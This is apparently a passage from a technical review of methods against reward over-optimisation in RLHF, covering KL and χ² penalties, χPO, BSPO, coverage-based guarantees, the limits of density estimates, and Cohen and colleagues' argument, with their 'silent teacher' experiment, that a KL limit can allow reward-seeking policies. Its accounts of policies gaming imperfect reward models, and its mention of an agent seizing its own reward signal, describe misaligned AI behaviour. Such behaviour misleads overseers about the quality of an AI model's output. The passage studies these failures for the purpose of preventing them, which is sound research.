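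In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the estimate. They trained policies with either a χ² or a KL penalty at several strengths, using five random seeds, and reported the median true reward at the best strength. It was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 for training with no penalty.

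Either penalty therefore prevented a severe loss, and the choice between them mattered much less. The difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation across seeds for KL (0.27), though the χ² runs varied less (0.07). χ² also generally did well over a wider range of strengths, so its clearer benefit, as in the χPO experiment, is that it is easier to tune.

Laidlaw and colleagues' four other environments include simulated traffic and insulin dosing. When the penalty compared the probabilities of individual actions, χ² beat KL on traffic but did slightly worse on the other three. It beat KL on all four when the penalty instead compared how often each policy reached each combination of state and action. The choice of comparison matters in tasks with many steps because small changes in each action can add up. For example, a dosing policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the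 base policy led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent when a model writes one response to one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Lowering the value of unsupported tokens

All the penalties so far use the reference model, but a reward model's reliability depends on the data used to train it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which estimates the distribution of the reward model's training data directly. Unlike DPO and χPO, BSPO samples online, so the policy generates new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them.

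Developers build most reward models by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep the original layer as well, so the same network can score a response and estimate how likely each next token would be in the preference data. They count a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below a threshold of 0.0001.

PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that BSPO modifies, trains a value function to predict the final score of a partly written response, and makes a token more likely if it leads to a higher value than expected. BSPO keeps the value function's usual training target after a supported token, but replaces it after an unsupported one with a fixed number lower than any value a real response could have (−15 in the main experiments). The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, whatever score the finished response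 might have received.

At first, a supported token can also lose value if the policy often follows it with an unsupported one. Dai and colleagues prove that this effect disappears once the policy uses only supported tokens. Supported tokens then have the same values as in ordinary training, and the method converges to the best policy within the support. In its ideal form, BSPO is therefore a hard support constraint on tokens. If each response in the example were a single token, BSPO would allow A, B and C, and the policy would always give C.

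To check whether unsupported tokens identify unreliable scores, Dai and colleagues paired responses from ordinary PPO training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and treated a larger "gold" reward model's judgments as correct. In one run, the smaller reward model ranked the better response higher 75.9% of the time when the new response contained only supported tokens, and 58.1% of the time otherwise. Two further runs gave 71.6% against 62.3%, and 74.8% against 59.0%. Unsupported tokens therefore help identify less reliable scores, but these results do not show that the tokens cause the errors, since they become more common late in training, when responses have also changed in other ways.

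In the main experiments, the gold reward model was based on Llama-3-8B, and the reward models that guided training had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The starting policy was Alpaca-7B, an open model trained to follow instructions. With most of the alternatives, the gold reward eventually fell while the estimated reward kept rising. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising at all three sizes and reached the highest level. It rose even at KL divergences beyond those where KL-penalised training began to over-optimise. This is good evidence that distance from the reference model is a poor measure of where a reward model fails.

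A second test used GPT-4o as the judge. BSPO's responses beat the initial model's 57.5% of the time after 79 training steps and 61.5% after 158. Plain PPO's win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8%, and that of an ensemble method that uses the lowest score from several reward models fell from 53.2% to 51.8%. The test did not include the usual practice, a KL penalty, so it does not show how much BSPO improves on that practice when the judge is not a reward model.

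Dai and colleagues also trained a DPO model, which won only 26% of its comparisons with BSPO. They attribute this mainly to BSPO's use of reinforcement learning, which lets it explore new responses in a way DPO can't. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether adding a support constraint to DPO would help.

BSPO worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001, but improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. A fixed threshold for each token is still a crude test of a whole response. A sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.001 passes, although the data would almost never contain it. BSPO can also penalise an excellent response for a single rare token, such as an unusual name. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, about 18% of 200-token responses drawn from the data's own distribution would contain at least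 one of them and be penalised.

### The methods side by side

The table applies each method to the three-response example. The density-term rows use the reference model as the density model, as in the previous section. The last two columns give the average reward, first if the estimates are right and then if C is really worth −1. The reference model's averages are 0.32 and 0.26. The settings are illustrative and the strengths are on different scales, so the table shows how the methods behave but does not rank them.

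| Method and setting | What it forbids | What it charges for | A / B / C | If estimates are right | If C is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | Only responses the reference model never gives | Logarithm of the density ratio | 0.435 / 0.473 / 0.092 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| KL penalty plus density term, β = λ = 1 | Only responses that either model never gives | Logarithm of the density ratio, and low density | 0.694 / 0.302 / 0.004 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
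| Density term alone, λ = 1 | Only responses with zero density | Low density | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.01 | Responses at or below the threshold | Nothing | 0 / 0 / 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Density-ratio cap, M = 10 | Ratios above 10 | Nothing below the cap | 0 / 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| χ² penalty, β = 1 | Only responses the reference model never gives | The density ratio itself | 0.476 / 0.470 / 0.054 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
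| χPO, β = 1 (exact optimum) | Only responses the reference model never gives | The density ratio and its logarithm | 0.583 / 0.378 / 0.039 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BSPO, token threshold 0.0001 | Unsupported tokens, through a very low value | Nothing among supported tokens | 0 / 0 / 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

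## What the theoretical guarantees require

Some of these methods have theorems that bound how much true reward a policy can lose because the estimates came from finite data. These bounds depend on coverage, which measures how well the data represent the responses a policy would give. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage among the fundamental challenges of learning from a fixed dataset.

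### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

If the reference model wrote the compared responses, one measure of coverage is the average density ratio from the previous section:

κ(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The value of κ is 1 for the reference model. In the three-response example, it is 1.4 for a policy that always gives A, 3.6 for always B and 50 for always C. The error in a policy's estimated reward can grow with the square root of κ, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with κ itself.

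Suppose a developer wants a policy that does nearly as well as always giving B. Under a single-policy guarantee, the amount of data needed depends on κ for the policy that always gives B, which is 3.6. Under an all-policy guarantee, it depends on the largest κ of any policy that training might return, which is 50 in the example. If the model could also produce a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the largest κ would be a million, and the all-policy guarantee would require about 280,000 times as much data as the single-policy guarantee.

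A short argument shows where the difference comes from. Let r(π) be a policy's true average reward, r̂(π) its estimate, and b(π) a limit on the error between them. If training picks the policy π̂ that maximises r̂(π) − b(π), then for any comparison policy π_c

r(π̂) ≥ r̂(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ r̂(π_c) − b(π_c) ≥ r(π_c) − 2b(π_c).

With an uncertainty penalty, the loss depends only on how well the data cover π_c. Researchers call this use of a penalty pessimism. If training maximises r̂(π) alone, the loss can be as large as b(π_c) + b(π̂). Nobody knows in advance which policy π̂ training will return, so the guarantee has to allow for the worst one.

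A single-policy guarantee usually holds for every comparison policy at once, including the reference model, so training cannot make the model much worse than it was. But Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, which include cyclic ones that no set of rewards can reproduce.

### What DPO needs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the coverage that DPO needs with the coverage that reinforcement learning on a reward model needs. It calls the reinforcement learning method online because that method samples responses from the policy. It measures coverage by the largest density ratio instead of the average. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant C_glo for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference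 model.

The counterexample has three responses, and the reference model produces only y₁ and y₂. If DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by a small amount η, their probabilities sum to exp(−η/β) instead of one, and the remainder goes to y₃. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.1, y₃ gets 9.5%. Because the reference model never produces y₃, the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, and the policy's score on the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity.

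This shows that a policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad, but not that training would produce such a policy. In a real language model, the reference probability of y₃ would be tiny instead of zero. If it were e^−200, the leak would add about 19 nats to the divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 1.9 units of reward, which is serious but finite.

Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough to bound DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective. The shortfall is at most a constant times C_glo √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses.

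Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. The trained policy must do at least as well as the reference model on estimated reward minus the KL penalty, so the penalty cannot exceed the largest possible gain in estimated reward, 2R′. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most 2R′/β. This bound can be loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20 nats, which still allows a policy to give 10% of its probability to a response that has become about e^200 times as likely. Song and colleagues recognise this problem and conjecture that KL-penalised reinforcement learning has no useful single-policy guarantee.

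Their method, HyPO, adds the missing penalty to DPO by subtracting λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), estimated from the policy's own responses, from the DPO objective. (It is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name.) Averaged over three seeds on Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, the win rate rose from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%.

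Song and colleagues' method closely resembles Wang and Ge's, since both add a score on the policy's own text to the DPO loss. With Song and colleagues' penalty, the policy improved while moving less. This supports the explanation that Wang and Ge's density term helps by counteracting drift, although the penalty also rewards entropy, which the density term does not.

The data do not always need to cover every response. Song and colleagues also study a case in which each response has known features and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. If the data cover the features well, DPO can make the best response more likely even though it never appears in the data, while making every response that does appear less likely. The drift toward the repetitive response D in the one-parameter example is the same kind of extrapolation, but with a bad result. Each added paragraph raises the reward by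 1 from A to C, so if D's five paragraphs had earned a reward of 5, the same drift would have been a large improvement.

For policies of this linear form, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) finds that training on a reward model with added pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. Its bound for DPO requires all-policy coverage, because DPO has no measure of uncertainty.

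### χPO's theorem

χPO, which builds a χ² penalty into the DPO loss, does have a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model writes both responses in each of n pairs, that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, and that the set Π of policies the model can represent includes the optimum of the penalised objective. They also assume that implicit rewards for the same prompt never differ by more than V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison policy π_c,

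r(π_c) − r(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √( κ(π_c) L / n ) + β κ(π_c) + V² e^(4R) L / (β n), with L = log( |Π| / δ ).

The sign ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. The first term comes from estimation error on the comparison policy's responses. The second is the penalty that χPO would apply to that policy. The third is the error on the learned policy's responses that remains after the penalty cancels the part that grows with κ(π̂).

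With the best β, the whole bound shrinks like √(κ(π_c)/n), but the best β depends on κ(π_c), which developers don't know. A β chosen without it gives a weaker bound that grows with κ(π_c) instead of √κ(π_c). Huang and colleagues also show that adding an imitation term to DPO, a common fix, doesn't give this kind of guarantee unless the set of policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models.

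Corrupted labels add an error that more data cannot remove. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, analyse a variant of χPO when a share α of the labels comes from an arbitrary source. Their bound is proportional to κ(π_c) · (√(L/n) + α). The α term does not shrink as the number of pairs n grows, and poor coverage magnifies it by increasing κ(π_c).

### Why the KL penalty lacks this guarantee

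The KL penalty grows too slowly for rare responses, as this example (not from Huang and colleagues' paper) shows. Suppose a log contains a million responses with recorded rewards. Two common responses each make up almost half of the reference model's output. Their true rewards are 0 and 0.07, and their estimates are accurate. A third response has a reference probability of one in a million and a true reward of −1, but its estimated reward is 1 because its single record happened to be high.

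The policy that always gives the better common response has a κ of only 2, so the data cover it very well. Even with the best choice of β, the KL-optimal policy has a loss of about 0.027 relative to it, not much below the reference model's 0.035. If β is below about 0.07, the KL-optimal policy puts much of its probability on the rare response. If β is large enough to prevent this, it barely favours the better common response over the worse one. With a χ² penalty and β = 0.01, the optimal policy's loss is about 0.0001, because it gives the worse common response no probability and the rare one less than 0.01%.

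More data help the KL penalty very little in problems like this. With n records, the misleading response can have a reference probability of 1/n, so β has to be at least about 1/log n. If the gap between the common responses is of the same size, the loss shrinks only like 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of records.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that, in a single-decision problem, maximising estimated reward minus the KL penalty can fail under single-policy coverage. Song and colleagues conjectured this kind of failure, but the proof is for observed rewards, not preferences.

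### Results that find KL useful

Other recent theorems seem to contradict this. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that a KL-penalised method with single-policy coverage can come within ε of the optimum using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, whereas χPO's bound requires a number proportional to 1/ε². *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) finds the same 1/ε rate when the two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped.

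These results measure shortfall differently. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), for example, measures it on the KL-penalised objective, whereas Huang and colleagues use reward alone. On the penalised objective, a policy's shortfall is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. When the error in the reward estimate is small, this shortfall grows with the square of the error. In the three-response example at β = 1, overestimating B's reward by 0.1 gives a shortfall of 0.0012, and overestimating it by 0.2 gives 0.0050. Errors in reward estimates usually shrink like 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/n.

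But the KL-optimal policy, which maximises the penalised objective, can earn less reward than another policy. In the example, it earns 0.66 at β = 1, while always giving B earns 1. To turn a guarantee on the penalised objective into one on reward alone, we have to add β KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) to the bound. This term is 1.27β when π_c always gives B, so keeping it below 0.01 requires β below 0.008.

At such small values the fast rate disappears. As *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* reports, the number of samples needed for a single decision is, up to constants and logarithms,

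K κ* / ( ε · max{ε, β} ),

where K is the number of possible responses and κ* measures how well the data cover the KL-optimal policy. For ε = 0.01, this is 100 K κ* at β = 1, but 10,000 K κ* once β is 0.01 or less.

The fast-rate methods in the 2025 analysis and the forward-KL paper also add explicit pessimism to the KL penalty by lowering reward estimates where data are scarce. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) lists several results that achieve fast rates without this step, but their bounds can be much weaker. One such method has a bound with a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β), where H is the number of decisions in a sequence. For one decision at β = 0.1, this factor is e^20, or about 485 million.

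The results are compatible. A KL penalty makes the optimum of the KL-regularised objective easier to learn, especially when β is large and the method also accounts for uncertainty. But the penalty alone does not ensure that the learned policy's reward is close to that of the best policy that the data cover well.

### Wang and Ge's theorem

Wang and Ge claim a single-policy guarantee for their density term, and say that it makes their method theoretically superior to DPO. Their Theorem 3.4.3 uses a different coverage coefficient, written Γ here to distinguish it from κ:

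Γ(π) = E_π[ 1 / π_ref(y|x) ].

They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R and that the set of policies Π contains the optimum of the objective. The proof also relies on Bradley–Terry labels and on pairs written by the reference model. It analyses a simplified objective:

r̂(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ Γ(π).

With u = (1 + e^R)² √(2L/n), where L is again log(|Π|/δ), the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every π_c,

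r(π_c) − r(π̂) ≤ u √Γ(π_c) + (β + λ) Γ(π_c) + u² / (4λ).

The proof has the same structure as the argument for pessimism above. Since π̂ maximises the objective, π_c cannot score higher on it. Wang and Ge limit the error in each policy's estimated reward by u√Γ, replace the comparison policy's KL divergence with the larger Γ(π_c), and drop the learned policy's KL penalty. This leaves

r(π_c) − r(π̂) ≤ u √Γ(π_c) + (β + λ) Γ(π_c) + [ u √Γ(π̂) − λ Γ(π̂) ].

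Only the square bracket depends on the learned policy. With z = √Γ(π̂), the bracket equals uz − λz², which is at most u²/(4λ) for any z. The penalty therefore removes the learned policy's coverage from the bound. DPO has no such penalty, so Wang and Ge's bound for DPO contains the largest Γ of any policy.

### Testing the theorem

This algebra is correct, but it does not support the claims Wang and Ge draw from it. The checks below are derived from their equations and do not appear in their paper.

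The theorem covers a different penalty from the one the algorithm uses. In the proof, the penalty on a response y is λ/π_ref(y), while in the algorithm it is λ times the negative logarithm of an estimated density. For a response with a probability of one in a million, these penalties are 1,000,000λ and 13.8λ. The possible error in the response's estimated reward grows like 1/√π_ref(y) as π_ref(y) shrinks. The proof's penalty eventually outgrows this error, but the logarithmic penalty does not, so the step in which the penalty cancels the error fails for the algorithm. Since rewards are bounded, the error can't exceed R, and a large enough λ could still cover it. But λ would have to be at least about R/log n, which brings back the slow rate of the KL penalty.

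The theorem's guaranteed improvement also comes from making the method more conservative rather than relaxing it. The analysed objective keeps the whole KL penalty and adds a second one, which falls hardest on rare responses. In the three-response example with β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy produces C only 0.09% of the time, compared with 9% under the KL penalty alone and 2% before training. The average estimated reward falls from 0.66 to 0.47.

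The KL penalty does not improve the guarantee. Its coefficient β appears only in the term (β + λ) Γ(π_c), so any positive β makes the bound worse. The penalty might have helped only through the learned policy's own divergence, which the proof drops. Taken literally, the theorem implies that β should be zero, which would mean replacing the KL penalty instead of adding to it.

The two bounds also do not prove that DPO does worse, because an upper bound on a loss can be far above the actual loss. Wang and Ge's method becomes DPO when λ = 0, yet their bound for the method goes to infinity as λ approaches zero. In the three-response example with u = 0.1 and a comparison policy that always gives B, their bound for DPO is 1.04 + 3.6β. Their bound for their own method can be as low as 0.38 + 3.6β, at λ = 0.026, but it is above DPO's whenever λ is below 0.003 or above 0.23.

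Song and colleagues' counterexample is better evidence that DPO can fail than a comparison of upper bounds, because it constructs a bad policy. A density term would prevent that failure, since y₃ has zero density and would therefore receive an infinite penalty. Enforcing the KL penalty on the policy's own responses during training would also prevent it.

The hotel data also break the theorem's assumptions, since the reference model wrote neither reply in any pair and the manager's reply always won. Even if the assumptions held, 1,200 pairs would be too few for the bound to be useful. With R = 1, a 5% chance of failure and only two possible policies, the first term of the bound is 1.08 √Γ(π_c). Γ is at least 1, so this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss.

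### The coefficient for long text

Wang and Ge's coefficient becomes enormous for realistic text. For the reference model itself,

Γ(π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · 1/π_ref(y) = the number of possible responses.

That number is 3 in the example. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and replies of exactly 100 tokens, it is about 10^448. A more concentrated policy has a smaller coefficient, but no policy's coefficient can be below 1/max π_ref(y), because every term in the average is at least that large. If the most likely reply has a probability of e^−100, Γ is at least e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10^43 for every policy. With R = 1, the first term of the bound falls below 1 only with more than 10^46 comparisons. Choosing a small λ does not make the rest of the bound small, because u²/(4λ) grows as λ shrinks.

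κ behaves much better. It is 1 for the reference model however many responses are possible. Suppose polite replies make up 28% of the reference model's output, spread over billions of wordings. A policy that writes only polite replies and keeps their relative frequencies has a κ of 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6, the same as always giving B in the example. Γ would also count all the wordings.

Even κ grows quickly as a policy moves away from the reference model. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so κ(π) is never less than e^KL. The DPO policy with a divergence of 69 nats in Song and colleagues' summarisation test therefore had a κ of at least e^69, or about 10^30. χPO's theorem gives no useful guarantee of competing with such a policy. κ must be well below the number of comparisons, n, so with a million comparisons the theorem can be informative only about policies within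 about 14 nats of the reference model. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling gives a similar limit.

Analysing text token by token still leaves a language model's guarantee dependent on coverage of whole responses. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) improves DPO's bound by measuring coverage of individual steps instead of whole sequences. The improvement can be large when different sequences lead to the same state. But a language model's state includes everything written so far, so covering the last step amounts to covering the whole response.

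### What survives

The cancelling step works for any penalty that grows at least as fast as the possible error. Wang and Ge's proof obtains κ = E_π[π/π_ref], then replaces it with the larger Γ. If the proof kept κ and the objective penalised it, the same steps would give a single-policy guarantee that does not include the number of possible responses. But that objective would contain a χ² penalty, which Huang and colleagues had already analysed.

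The theorem as written can still apply when the set of responses is small. Suppose a hotel chooses among ten reply templates for one kind of complaint, and its reference policy uses each at least 5% of the time. Γ is then at most 20 for every policy. With R = 1, β = 0 and the best λ, choosing among the ten policies that each always use a single template would require up to about 16 million comparisons to guarantee a loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence. In practice, far fewer would probably be enough, because much of that number comes from worst-case constants.

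## Why probable text is not always safe text

A hotel with ten reply templates can count how often its managers use each one, but counting doesn't work for free-form replies because almost every long reply is unique. Support methods for text therefore use a model to estimate how probable a reply is, and assume that the policy can safely produce replies with high estimates.

### No single threshold fits every length

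A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are never zero, so every string has some probability, and a support constraint that only requires a probability above zero excludes nothing.

A positive probability threshold favours short replies over long ones. Suppose ordinary text averages a log-probability of −1 nat per token, so a typical 100-token reply has a log-probability of −100 and a typical 200-token reply −200. A log-probability threshold of −150 would exclude the typical 200-token reply but admit a reply of 14 nonsense tokens at −10 nats each, which totals −140.

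With a density term, the same bias becomes a gradual preference for shorter replies. With λ = 0.01, the 200-token reply loses one unit of reward relative to the 100-token reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would have to prefer the longer reply 73% of the time to offset this loss. The KL penalty largely avoids the problem because it compares the probabilities of the same text under two models. If both models give the long reply a log-probability of about −200, the difference is close to zero.

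Wang and Ge sum their density scores over tokens without dividing by length, so their term should favour short replies. But adding the term raised recall in their tests, which suggests that the bias was weak there. Perhaps λ was small, or the DPO loss counteracted the bias.

Developers can instead test each token separately, as BSPO does, or test the average log-probability per token. Each version makes its own mistakes. In this table, ordinary tokens again cost one nat, and an unusual name costs 15:

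| Test | Bad text that passes | Good text that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply: log-probability above −150 | 14 nonsense tokens at 10 nats each (−140) | An ordinary 200-token reply (−200) |
| Every token: probability above 0.0001 | A sentence repeated until each repetition is predictable | Any reply with the unusual name |
| Average per token: above −1.5 | 20 nonsense tokens at 10 nats each, then 980 tokens of boilerplate at 0.1 nats each (−0.3) | A ten-token reply with the unusual name (−2.4) |

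The token test is more likely to reject long replies, which have more chances to include a rare token, while a test on the average is more likely to reject short ones, because the average varies more for short texts. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, reports that the average log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.83 for 64-token human texts and 0.42 for 512-token ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off one nat below the mean would reject about 11% of the short texts and 1% of the long ones. The mean also varies by subject, from −2.08 for web text to −2.44 for academic writing, so a cut-off tuned on one kind of text would be too strict or too lenient for another.

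### What an average can hide

In a 200-token reply, reducing one token's log-probability from −1 to −15 nats lowers the average log-probability per token by only 0.07 nats, even if that token is the dose in a medical answer.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, in transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model can confidently copy every initial stretch of some endless string, then at every large enough length there is another string that it fails to copy, even though the correct copy has almost the same perplexity as for the first string. The more confident the model is on the first string, the lower the perplexity on the string it gets wrong.

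A test on Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, compared strings of zeros with the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the model became very unlikely to produce the final 1, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The measurements were noisy, partly because the model was sometimes likely to end its answer early.

### The likeliest reply may be empty

A density term with enough weight pushes the policy toward the most probable text, which is often bad. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively for a translation model's most probable output and found that it was empty for more than half of the test sentences.

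*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) extended the search to language models with seven billion parameters. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base LLaMA model, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of the others repeated the prompt. Even after fine-tuning, open-ended questions tended to produce empty responses.

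A model's most probable output can be a bad text even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a dataset drawn mostly from 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, with a small share of examples drawn from ten bad texts. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable output once the share of bad examples exceeds about 8 × 10^−30. Just above that share, sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad text, but a search for the most probable output would always find one.

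Suppose an empty reply has a probability of one in a million, or a log-probability of about −13.8, and a good 200-token reply has a log-probability of −200. A density term with weight λ = 0.01 then favours the empty reply by 1.86 units of reward. A hard threshold does not favour it, but any threshold low enough to admit the good reply also admits the empty one, so rejecting it depends on the reward estimate. Dividing log-probability by length removes the empty reply's advantage, but a long reply that copies the prompt still has one.

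Favouring probable text can also improve quality. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, each word of a good 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Only about one story in 38,000 is free of errors, but the most probable version of any story is the one without errors. (They give the probability of an error-free story as 10^−100, which is actually the probability that every word is misspelled.) Similarly, a density term could remove scattered hostile sentences from managers' replies if each is less likely than a polite alternative.

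Best-of-N sampling avoids most of the trap, because the one-in-a-million empty reply will rarely be among the samples.

### When the density estimate is wrong

The density may also be wrong. Wang and Ge's score is a lower bound on the log-density, and a gap of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens. With a hard threshold, this error is on the cautious side, because any reply whose lower bound is above the threshold must also have a log-density above it. But the threshold can still accept unfamiliar text if the model gives that text too high a density.

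Image models make this mistake. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of generative model, including VAEs, on photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks. All three gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of objects. The researchers examined one of the models, Glow, in more detail because it computes exact densities. New photographs of objects averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. The error appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to the photographs of objects.

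Researchers disagree about the cause. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) lists several explanations, including a bias towards simple images, errors in the learned density, and the fact that the region of highest density may not contain typical examples. According to the paper, the problem is rare in tabular data, so results from images may not carry over to text.

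Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on posts from online newsgroups and tested whether low likelihood could identify text from elsewhere. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random outside text gets a lower likelihood than a random newsgroup post, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On short sentences from film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.008, meaning it almost always gave the outside text a higher likelihood. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since the newsgroup posts were much longer. On another set of film reviews, the score was 0.755.

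Dividing the likelihood under the fine-tuned model by the likelihood under the original model raised both scores to 1.000. Like the KL penalty, this ratio compares two probabilities of the same text, so most of the effect of length cancels. But the ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages, at 0.866 against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because spammers deliberately misspell words, while the ratio works best when foreign text is ordinary language. The ratio might similarly fail to detect when a policy starts producing garbled text.

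Perplexity, which averages over tokens, does not solve the problem either. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its perplexity was usually lower on these than on BBC articles, so perplexity was worse than chance at detecting them, with an AUROC of 0.424. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". They got a much better AUROC, 0.958, by measuring how far the model's internal representation of a summary lies from those of the training summaries, relative to a broad background set. In a similar test of translation, however, no method reliably identified legal text as unlike the training data.

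Density estimates do carry some information about the data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compared the perplexity of statements under OLMo, a family of open models, with counts of word sequences in the models' public training data, and found a high correlation. The tokens that BSPO classed as unsupported also helped to identify unreliable reward scores. But density estimates are harder to use as a support constraint than as a detector, because training pushes the model toward text that gets a high reward and still satisfies the constraint.

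### Why a good imitator can permit inhuman behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this search can defeat even a tight KL limit. They consider a reference model that imitates a trusted person. Suppose the person never does X, but the model gives X a probability of 1%. The model is still a good imitation, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A policy that always does X has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from the person. Imitation training keeps the person's divergence from the model small, but it does not ensure that a policy close to the model is close to the person.

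Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. For every program that predicts normal behaviour, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then pursues reward as effectively as possible. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then.

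After the event, the imitator must therefore give reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. A policy that adopts this behaviour has a total divergence of at most about 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues. With Δ = 20, that is less than 14 nats. More training data barely helps. It will include some of the simple events that had never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

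The result matters if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as an agent taking control of its own reward signal. Cohen and colleagues treat this as plausible for very capable agents but do not prove it. The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists within the KL limit, but not that training would find it.

### The silent teacher

In their experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, was both the student and the reference model. The policy received more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the policy half the maximum reward. The policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

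With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of its budget on the same strategy and succeeded only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained base model to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy.

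A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. They infer that the policy was further from the process that produced the data than from the model. They also ran longer conversations with the same total budget, which lowers the divergence per token. Silence was about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. A token-level support test would have a similar weakness, since each silence after the first few is probable given the text so far.

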